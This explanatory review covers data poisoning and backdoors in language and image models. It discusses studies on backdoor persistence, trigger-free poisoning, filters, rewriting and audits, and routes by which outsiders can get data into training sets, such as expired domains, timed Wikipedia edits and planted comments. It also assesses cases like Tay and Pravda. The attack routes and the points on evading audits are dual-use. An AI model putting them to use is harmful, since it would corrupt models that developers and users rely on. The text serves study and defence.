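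An attacker who supplies the model can design a backdoor to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies a released model that a developer trains further. Instruction tuning cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, but reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what remained. A backdoor designed to persist still had a 76% success rate in one model at the end of training. Someone who only contributes web data could not carry out this attack, but the result shows that further training on clean data is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor from a model of unknown origin.

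### False medical information

An attacker can also try to teach a model false information without using a trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this with medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, they added false AI-written articles to the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, also concludes that a small amount of misinformation can produce models that endanger patients.

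A web contributor could write such articles and would not need to present a trigger later, because patients and doctors would ask the relevant questions themselves. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be about 1,550 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is about six times their 250, but someone could still produce that many by generating the text automatically.

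Measuring poison as a share of the whole dataset can make this kind of attack look weaker than it is. If text about one drug makes up 0.01% of the data, poison amounting to 0.001% is a tenth of the model's training text about that drug. The knife seller would have the same advantage with a product that few other people write about.

The poisoned medical models scored as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks. The team therefore built a check that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, and the check can only work where the database covers the subject. A clinical review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, recommends checks of this kind but describes malicious instructions in retrieved documents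 as a more pressing risk for many deployed tools.

### When the share of poison matters

*Phantom Transfer* shows that the share of poisoned data can matter, not only the number of poisons. Its attack plants answers in the fine-tuning data that make a model favour a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, without mentioning it. The paper measures success by asking the model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, country or leader. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Doubling the number of poisons made little difference because the share stayed at 40%.

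The two results may be compatible. Souly and colleagues' trigger appears in no clean document, so adding clean text does little to weaken the backdoor. The *Phantom Transfer* experiment had no trigger. Its poisons taught the model a general habit through ordinary requests, and clean answers to ordinary requests probably weakened that habit.

If that is right, a web contributor could not use this attack on a large, mostly clean dataset. Most of the datasets in *Phantom Transfer* were entirely poisoned, and its main backdoor experiment used an equal mix of poisoned and clean examples. The attacker had to supply whole answers, as a dataset publisher does.

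*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite, since 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones worked without a trigger phrase. The attack makes a model insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. For 11 of the 12 models tested, at least one version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, but the average success rate across all versions and models was 38.8%.

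However, none of the 1,000 clean examples in the fine-tuning data asked for a poem. Only the poisons did, so the task itself worked much like a rare trigger. In a dataset that already contained 500 clean poems, 10 poisons would probably have less effect. Training also repeated each poison six times, once in each pass through the data.

The training method made an even bigger difference. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, and 4.7% when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poisons in fewer parameters. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times higher. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90, so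 it may account for part of the gap.

Sun and colleagues also reduced the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7% by training the models to predict the instructions as well as the answers. This is easy to do, but they did not test it against an attacker who expects it, and they did not test any filters.

They found no significant link between a model's size and the attack's success, whereas *Phantom Transfer* and Hu and colleagues report stronger effects in larger models. The attacks and training methods differ too much to say yet that larger models are generally easier to poison.

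Sun and colleagues' attacker, like the one in *Phantom Transfer*, has to write both instructions and answers. A web contributor could do that only if the developer turned web pages into fine-tuning examples without changing the answers.

### Can filters or rewriting remove the poison?

*Phantom Transfer* tested 11 data-level defences, including a random-deletion control. Even when the defender knew the attack, word-frequency checks and filters using another language model found less than 6% of the poisons. Paraphrasing every answer worked better in some cases. The table gives the percentage of the 50 questions that the trained model answered by naming the attacker's subject.

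| Model | Subject | 10% deleted at random | Filter that knows the attack | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 |

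The paper calls the reductions from the strongest defences "marginal", which seems to understate a fall from 78% to 24%. However, no defence worked reliably, and one result got worse after paraphrasing. A classifier trained on known poisons from the same attack reduced the rate for Stalin to zero on GPT-4.1 Mini, but the rates for the other three subjects stayed between 34% and 56%.

Fully poisoned data is an especially hard test for filters. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, for example, had no clean majority to compare the poisons with, and a filter that removes 6% of such a dataset leaves only poisoned examples. These tests therefore give little evidence of whether the same filters would find a few subtle poisons among many clean examples.

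Rewriting worked better in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026), where another language model rewrites every training example before fine-tuning. In guided rewriting, that model also receives harmless examples on similar subjects, which it can use as a guide. In tests on five known backdoor attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, guided rewriting cut the average success rate of the attacks from 74.6% to 30.7%, while plain paraphrasing cut it to 41.0%. In one timing test, guided rewriting made the whole process 38.5% longer.

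Their backdoors join a visible trigger to a harmful answer. Rewriting can change the trigger or the answer, and either change may break the link between them. In *Phantom Transfer*, the answers are harmless and the signal seems to lie in small choices of wording and framing. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning may keep enough of those choices for the attack to work.

Halloran and Bhatt's second experiment also shows the limits of paraphrasing. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 2% of which had harmful content but no trigger. The attack raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 2.1% to 72.0%. With plain paraphrasing the figure was 73.3%, probably because the harm was in the meaning of the answers. Guided rewriting lowered it to 33.4%, still far above the original 2.1%.

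Halloran and Bhatt prove that, under their assumptions, harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. The proof doesn't set a minimum probability, and the experiments used existing attacks not designed to survive rewriting. Guided rewriting might do better than paraphrasing against *Phantom Transfer*, but it steers text away from harmful content, and that attack's poisoned examples contain almost none.

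In both of Halloran and Bhatt's experiments, the attacker supplied whole answers. These attacks would not be possible in that form if the marketplace's own staff wrote the answers. Rewriting all pretraining text would protect against web contributors too, but it would be a much larger job than rewriting a fine-tuning set.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit tests the model after training, so it can reveal a problem that a data filter missed or that the developer inherited from a model someone else pretrained. Ordinary capability tests are a poor substitute. Sun and colleagues' poisoned models scored within about 1 percentage point of the originals on average, and Hu and colleagues found no sign of the backdoor in their models' scores on clean tasks.

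*Phantom Transfer* tried several kinds of audit on models poisoned to favour Reagan. One audit asked the model directly about its preferences, and a second model judged the answers. The judge flagged a problem in 100% of cases, but also in 30% of cases with an unpoisoned model, so a developer would have to investigate many false alarms. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Another audit, which started the model's reply with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let it finish the sentence, had mixed results.

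The direct questions and unfinished sentences were much less effective when the model favoured Catholicism only after a mention of Reagan. An auditor has to come across the trigger to see the behaviour. If a suitable trigger appears in one of every 10,000 test questions, an audit with 1,000 questions has less than a 10% chance of including one, since $1-0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.095$. Even when the trigger appears, the model may behave normally.

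Auditors who can inspect a model's internal activity may not need to find the trigger to detect a backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt cite two studies of this approach. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected some backdoors this way, but Yan and colleagues (2025) later found that such detection depends heavily on how much poison the attacker used.

A developer can instead monitor the model's output during use. CleanGen, a method that replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, reduced the average success rate of backdoor attacks in Halloran and Bhatt's tests from 74.6% to 49.0%. In their timing test, it increased the time to generate answers from 0.3 to 29.3 minutes.

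Audits are easier when the developer can guess what an attacker wants. The marketplace knows that sellers want banned knives to pass, so it could ask its model about every banned product. These questions would probably expose a model that always labels the Kestrel a kitchen tool, but not one that does so only when a listing contains the seller's trigger.

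## Can outsiders get data into real training sets?

In most experiments so far, researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves. The knife seller is an outsider, so the marketplace's scraper must visit the pages with the poisoned pictures, and the pictures must then survive any processing the marketplace does before training.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways a stranger could get material into the large public datasets that many developers use. Both rely on web pages changing over time.

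### Web addresses that change hands

Storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive, and sharing them raises copyright and privacy problems. Many dataset maintainers therefore publish only a list of web addresses with a caption or name for each picture, and users download the pictures themselves. The pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. If a website's owner stops paying to renew its domain (its registered name), someone else can buy the domain and serve different pictures from the old addresses.

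Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets of this kind and later added three newer ones. The table's last column gives the minimum share of each dataset that an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on expired domains.

| Dataset | Released | Size in millions | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
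| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
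| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

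This attacker can't edit the captions, but that restriction matters less than it does for the knife seller, because nobody relabels the new picture and it gets the old picture's caption. Someone who bought an address with the caption "stainless steel spatula" could serve the knife photograph from it, and the training set would then falsely label the knife as a spatula.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. They chose 20 target pictures, replaced 1,000 other pictures with copies of each one (about 0.00025% of the dataset per target), and trained a model that matches pictures with text. They tried to make the model put each of ten targets in a particular false category and succeeded with six. The other ten were harmless pictures that they wanted a filter for unsafe images to flag, and it flagged nine. Buying the addresses for each set of ten would have cost at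 most $1,000.

People still download these lists and fetch the pictures. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. They answered every picture request with an error message, so they didn't poison anyone's data. Their work shows that the attack was feasible, but they didn't attack a deployed model, and they found no sign that anyone else had used the method.

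The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where ordinary checks on downloaded files are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks, and that the three newer datasets came out without them even after the first version of the paper.

### Copies made before a correction

The second method applies to sites that anyone can edit. Volunteers often remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but developers usually train on complete copies that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. If Wikipedia copies an article after someone vandalises it and before a volunteer fixes it, the false text stays in that copy permanently.

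The schedule for copying Wikipedia articles was predictable, so an attacker could time edits to be included in the copy. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got changes into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

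How much poisoning Wikipedia matters depends on how much of a model's training text comes from it. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public collection of training text. Changing 6.5% of those articles would affect about 0.004% of the collection. But an attack that needs only 250 documents would still require changing only a small part of Wikipedia.

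### Do attackers really control 10% of the data?

Most companies don't publish their training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public.

Outsiders can contribute to a dataset even if they cannot access it. The marketplace would also say that outsiders cannot access its training set, although strangers posted the pictures. Among respondents with inaccessible data, 47.1% took none of it from public sources, at least 42% took some, and 10% took more than three-quarters.

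Outsiders may also influence models indirectly. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models that someone else had trained. A company that does this could use only its own data and still inherit the effects of poisoned web pages.

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the attacks researchers study. Of 16 papers on indiscriminate poisoning, 13 assumed an attacker who alters 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10% to 30% and 12 assumed less. But fewer than 11% of respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, and most took less than that or much more.

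The share of public data is only an upper limit on what a single outsider could control. If a fifth of the marketplace's pictures come from the web, the knife seller is one of the thousands of people who supply that fifth.

Cinà and colleagues raise a similar objection. They point to an attack by Feng and colleagues that needs control over the entire training set, and want research to focus on attackers who control only a few examples.

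The objection is weaker for targeted attacks and backdoors. Grosse and colleagues themselves cite attacks on image classifiers that use less than 3% of the data. The LAION-400M experiment used a far smaller share for each target, from domains that anyone could have bought.

The researchers ran the survey between April and July 2023, before many companies had begun to build products on large language models, and did not invite people who only used tools like ChatGPT. More than three-quarters of respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The survey gives a reasonable picture of ordinary industrial machine learning at that time, but provides little evidence about the few companies that pretrain the largest language models, which depend heavily on web text.

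### From web page to training set

A planted web page can drop out at several points before training. The crawler, the program that collects pages, may never visit it. Software that extracts the main text may discard the planted part along with menus and other clutter. Filters remove pages that seem too short, too repetitive or poorly written. Deduplication removes copies, and the developer may then train on only a sample of what is left. If an attacker publishes $N$ pages, the expected number that reach the model is

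$$N\times p_{\text{crawl}}\times p_{\text{text}}\times p_{\text{filter}}\times p_{\text{dedup}}\times p_{\text{sample}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of the remaining pages that gets through that step.

To take invented numbers, suppose the crawler finds half of the attacker's pages and text extraction keeps the planted text on 80% of those. The filters then keep a quarter, deduplication removes nothing, and the developer trains on half of the rest. The overall survival rate is

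$$0.5\times 0.8\times 0.25\times 1\times 0.5=0.05.$$

At 5%, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set has to publish $250/0.05=5{,}000$.

An average can be misleading because similar pages tend to be kept or removed together. If all 5,000 pages are copies of one another, deduplication may leave only one. If they are all on one website and the developer blocks that site, none will reach the training set.

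Graf and colleagues measured how often comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites would survive into training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the saved pages with short questions and answers, then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. Each percentage in the table is a share of the pages that passed the previous step.

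| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compared whole pages, and two pages with the same comment still differ elsewhere. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, didn't work because Common Crawl saves a page before its ads load.

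At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. That figure assumes the attacker picks pages at random, and most web pages have no comment section. If the attacker tried only pages with comment sections, the survival rate would be about 4%, and they would need to try around 6,300. The simulation did not include moderators, login requirements or spam protection, which would raise the number of pages needed.

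Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This is true of the number of documents, but reaching 0.13% would require comments on every suitable page in the archive. The planted text would also be a small part of each page. The comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with one short comment each would have the same effect.

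To test whether such comments can influence a model, the researchers trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the passages made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the attacker's company 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the difference was only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance because there were 20 test items for each pair of companies.

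Even 0.001% of the training data amounts to many comments. The largest model learned from roughly 52 billion tokens, so the passages came to about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of average length. With a 4% survival rate, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments. That may be possible with automated accounts, but it is much harder than publishing a few hundred documents.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

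All of these survival rates come from one set of public filters. The companies that build the largest models may crawl different sites and filter more strictly, and they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

### What crawlers have already collected

Some website owners now try to poison AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools made to do this or to waste crawlers' time. One tool, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes. Others, called crawler tarpits, keep crawlers busy with an endless series of generated pages.

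From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources, 495 of them from a tarpit called Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public dataset for pretraining language models. So outsiders' junk text has reached at least one released training set, though a single page is unlikely to affect a model.

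The tools' own developers ran all three sources. Zhang and colleagues checked five other sites that Reddit users had said ran such tools, and found no tool output from any of them in the archive. One site blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another generated its text in the visitor's browser, where Common Crawl couldn't record it. A website owner who installs one of these tools may never get its output into a dataset.

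Quality filters did little to stop the material once it looked normal. Reviewers found mistakes in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public filtering process for programming data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. That process takes code from GitHub rather than from web pages, so someone would first have to upload the bad code there. Only 16.4% of the tarpits' text passed filtering, but this rose to 91.9% when the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

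These filters check whether a document has the form of good writing or good code, not whether it is correct. They are useful against spam, but they would not remove a fluent page for calling the Kestrel folding knife a kitchen tool.

Meanwhile, some honest publishers are blocking AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, another public text dataset, became fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a web services company, had chosen to block them. If honest publishers block crawlers and attackers don't, each planted page makes up a larger share of the data collected. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

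### Checking where the data came from

Provenance defences check where a document came from and whether it has changed, so they can work even if its content looks normal. Most are ordinary security measures that don't require knowing how a poison works.

The simplest defence against expired domains is a cryptographic hash of each picture, which changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash with each address, and the user discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers added hashes to six of the ten datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check the hashes.

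Checking hashes can remove a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match it.

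Hashes also help only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them, but nearly all of the popular download scripts ignored them. The LAION-400M maintainers made checking optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. A hash doesn't protect against the knife seller, whose pictures are poisoned before anyone collects them. It would only show that the marketplace had received the seller's original file.

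Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order over a day. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random time would miss the copy in about 90% of cases ($1-2.5/24\approx 0.90$). This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. They told Wikipedia about the problem and proposed both changes. Cinà and colleagues likewise recommend collecting data at different times and places. This helps against short-lived changes but not against a page the attacker owns and can leave online for years.

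Common Crawl is harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare it with and no editors review its pages. A developer could accept only sources on an approved list, but would lose much of the variety that makes web data useful. An approved domain may also expire and pass to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control more sites. This rule would also remove legitimate pictures that appear only once.

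Limits on each source could help the marketplace more. If it accepted at most five pictures per account, the seller would need five accounts to supply 25 poisons and 100 to supply 500. The marketplace could make those accounts harder to get by requiring them to be several years old or have a verified owner.

A limit per website would do little about comments, because one attacker can leave a single comment on each of thousands of respectable sites. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them more strictly than the rest of the page. Developers could also compare older and newer copies of a page and be more suspicious of recently added comments. Website owners can help by requiring people to log in before commenting. WordPress, a publishing system, runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in the sample, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites.

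Records of where each example came from remain useful after an attack. Cinà and colleagues recommend keeping them so that a developer can identify and exclude malicious contributors. If the marketplace discovered one of the seller's poisons, it could find and delete everything from the same account, then retrain. Retraining a large language model from scratch could be far too expensive, so its developer would benefit much more from checking sources before training.

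## Has poisoning harmed deployed systems?

People have tried to feed bad data to AI systems, and some systems have then given false or offensive answers. Confirming a case of harmful poisoning requires evidence that someone planted the data on purpose, a developer trained on it, the training changed the model's behaviour, and the change did harm. None of the cases below clearly meets all four conditions, though Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016, comes closest.

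| Case | Planted on purpose | Entered training | Changed the model | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Yes, according to Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites | Probably | In a web archive, but not traced to a model | Not shown | False answers, probably from web searches |
| Nightshade, a tool that artists use on their own pictures | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
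| Poison Fountain, a 2026 campaign against AI crawlers | Yes | 14 documents in a web archive | Not shown | Not shown |
| False news that Reddit users posted in 2026 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | A false answer, probably from a web search |
| Web-dataset research, 2023 | By researchers | In an experiment | In an experiment | No |
| Warfarin dosing research, 2018 | By researchers | In an experiment | In an experiment | No |

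"Not shown" means that the accounts discussed here give no evidence of it.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to pick up conversational habits from users aged 18 to 24, on 23 March 2016. Users sent it racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes this as poisoning through Tay's "real-time learning mechanism".

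Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld reported at the time that Peter Lee, who wrote the apology, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both echoed the phrase and learned it.

Tay's behaviour counts as poisoning only if Tay learned it from users. If Tay merely echoed what a user had just typed, no training was involved. If it stored the phrase and later used it with other people, this was a very easy form of poisoning, because users wrote the exact words that Tay learned to produce. The harm is well documented, but Microsoft never disclosed which of these happened.

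The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes Microsoft's apology. The entry's heading mentions Tay's offensive posts but not their cause. The entry is good evidence that something went wrong, but not that poisoning was responsible.

### Training or a web search?

A chatbot that looks up web pages while answering (retrieval) can repeat a false claim from a page it was never trained on. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the claim can disappear from the chatbot's answers once someone deletes or blocks the page.

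*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Schneier on Security, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs. The page was entirely false and ranked its author first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating its claims. Despite the post's title, this speed suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page when answering and did not learn its claims in training, since a developer is very unlikely to have collected the page, trained a large model on it and released that model within a day.

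Retrieval also seems the best explanation for a false AI summary from the search engine DuckDuckGo, which said that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after his vice-president bit him. According to Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?*, the system may have taken the story from r/poisonAI, a Reddit community that posts false news for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the community, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August.

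The same posts could still enter training later. DuckDuckGo uses models from outside suppliers, including Google and OpenAI, as Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* points out. Google has had an agreement since 2024 that lets it train on Reddit posts, and Forsal.pl reports that OpenAI has a similar one. The rabies story doesn't show that either company has trained on the false posts.

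### The dispute over Pravda

The Pravda network has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda, partly with AI tools. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that popular models repeated the network's claims up to 33% of the time around the end of 2024, according to the researcher Mateusz Łabuz in Forsal.pl.

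Hershkovitz attributes the network's influence to training, and writes that the network "successfully poisons AI training data" used by ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The memorandum's own summary claims only that models may later train on the material or retrieve it. DFRLab instead describes NewsGuard's findings, and its own earlier ones, as evidence about retrieval.

The timing suggests that the chatbots found the false claims through web search rather than learning them in training. In November 2024, Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site. That is very little to explain what chatbots were saying a few weeks later, especially since developers collect training data well before they release a model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because large developers also run their own crawlers. A better test would be to ask the same model the same questions with web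 search on and off. If the false claims appeared only with search on, training would not be the cause.

The archive has since collected many more of the site's pages, and held about 40,000 by November 2025. A single monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share of the text on a narrow subject could be much larger, particularly in languages with little other material.

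DFRLab predicts that this will "almost certainly" skew future models. That seems too confident, because nobody has measured how much of the material gets through developers' filters or how it then affects models. The audit also cites Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but those trained models to produce gibberish, which is quite different from changing their answers about a war.

To find out what a model had trained on, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large public model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. If the model reproduces a long article nearly word for word, it almost certainly saw that text in training. The method couldn't settle the question about Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and the network published most of its material later. Results for other propaganda varied:

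- The model reproduced almost all of an article from January 2023 by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, which made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- It reproduced nothing from a website run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
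- It reproduced nothing from the ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a network of websites that spread Chinese state media. These pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived copies were empty.
- It did reproduce a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster. The Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases, which load without JavaScript.

The RT article is good evidence that propaganda has entered a major model's training data, but weaker evidence of poisoning, because a broadcaster has reasons to publish such an article even if no AI system is ever trained on it. The test also shows only that the model memorised the text, not that it gave anyone a false answer because of it. The Doppelgänger result does not rule out that those pages were in the training data, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

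Wikipedia is another possible route. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions, including 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian one. Some edits also changed the articles' wording, for example by describing the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an "internal conflict". A developer who trained on those versions would take in the altered text without visiting a Pravda site. That would meet the first two tests, but the effect on a model would still need to be measured.

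### Is the threat still hypothetical?

Hershkovitz concludes in a memorandum that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The conclusion relies on four main cases that Hershkovitz calls "real-world": Tay, Pravda and two research demonstrations.

One of these is the work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and expired web addresses. The memorandum introduces it as poisoning by "technically sophisticated adversaries", but the researchers did the poisoning themselves, and only to their own copy of a dataset.

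In a 2018 study, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the training data of models that predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. This changed the recommended dose for three-quarters of patients by an average of 93%, and for a tenth of patients by 359%. Errors that large could kill people, because too much warfarin can cause fatal bleeding and too little can allow clots to form. But the experiment used patient records from a research dataset, and nobody received a wrong dose.

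The claim is correct if "no longer hypothetical" means that attacks are feasible and that people are attempting them. Of the four cases, only Tay may show that poisoned training data has harmed a deployed system.

The memorandum also refers to "several recent poisoning incidents" that investigators traced to contractors and firms working with governments, but names none of them. The footnote lists mainly academic papers about possible attacks. Its examples of governments working with outsiders are NotPetya, a destructive computer virus that had nothing to do with training data, and a pro-Chinese group of Wikipedia editors.

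### Protest poisoning

The clearest attempts to poison training data come from people who do it openly. Artists use Nightshade to alter their pictures before posting them, in order to damage image generators trained on them without permission. These artists have about the same powers as the knife seller, except that a developer may also use their captions as labels. Hershkovitz describes Nightshade as a way to protest and to protect artists' work, and does not include it among the four main cases.

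Poison Fountain aims to get AI companies' crawlers to collect enough bad data to sabotage the companies' models, according to Futurism. A source told The Register, which first reported the story, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The claim about their employers rests on that one source. If it is true, the members would know more than most outsiders about which data gets through the filters.

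Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 14 of the project's documents in Common Crawl, which suggests that little of its material has reached shared datasets so far. Other crawlers may have collected more. Because the project operates openly, developers can block its known addresses or train a filter on its published examples.

### What weak detection could hide

The lack of confirmed cases would be more reassuring if poisoning were easy to notice. Suppose that $n$ attacks have succeeded and that each has a chance $d$ of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has heard of any of them is

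$$(1-d)^n.$$

With 100 successful attacks, the probability of having no confirmed case is about 37% if $d$ is 1%, but only 0.6% if $d$ is 5%. So if very few attacks come to light, dozens could have succeeded without a confirmed case.

Nobody knows the true value of $d$, but there are reasons to think it is low. Hershkovitz points out that a poisoned model's failures may look like normal errors. If the marketplace found that its software had let a banned knife through, it would probably assume the classifier had made an ordinary mistake, and it would have little reason to search its training data for altered photographs of vegetable peelers.

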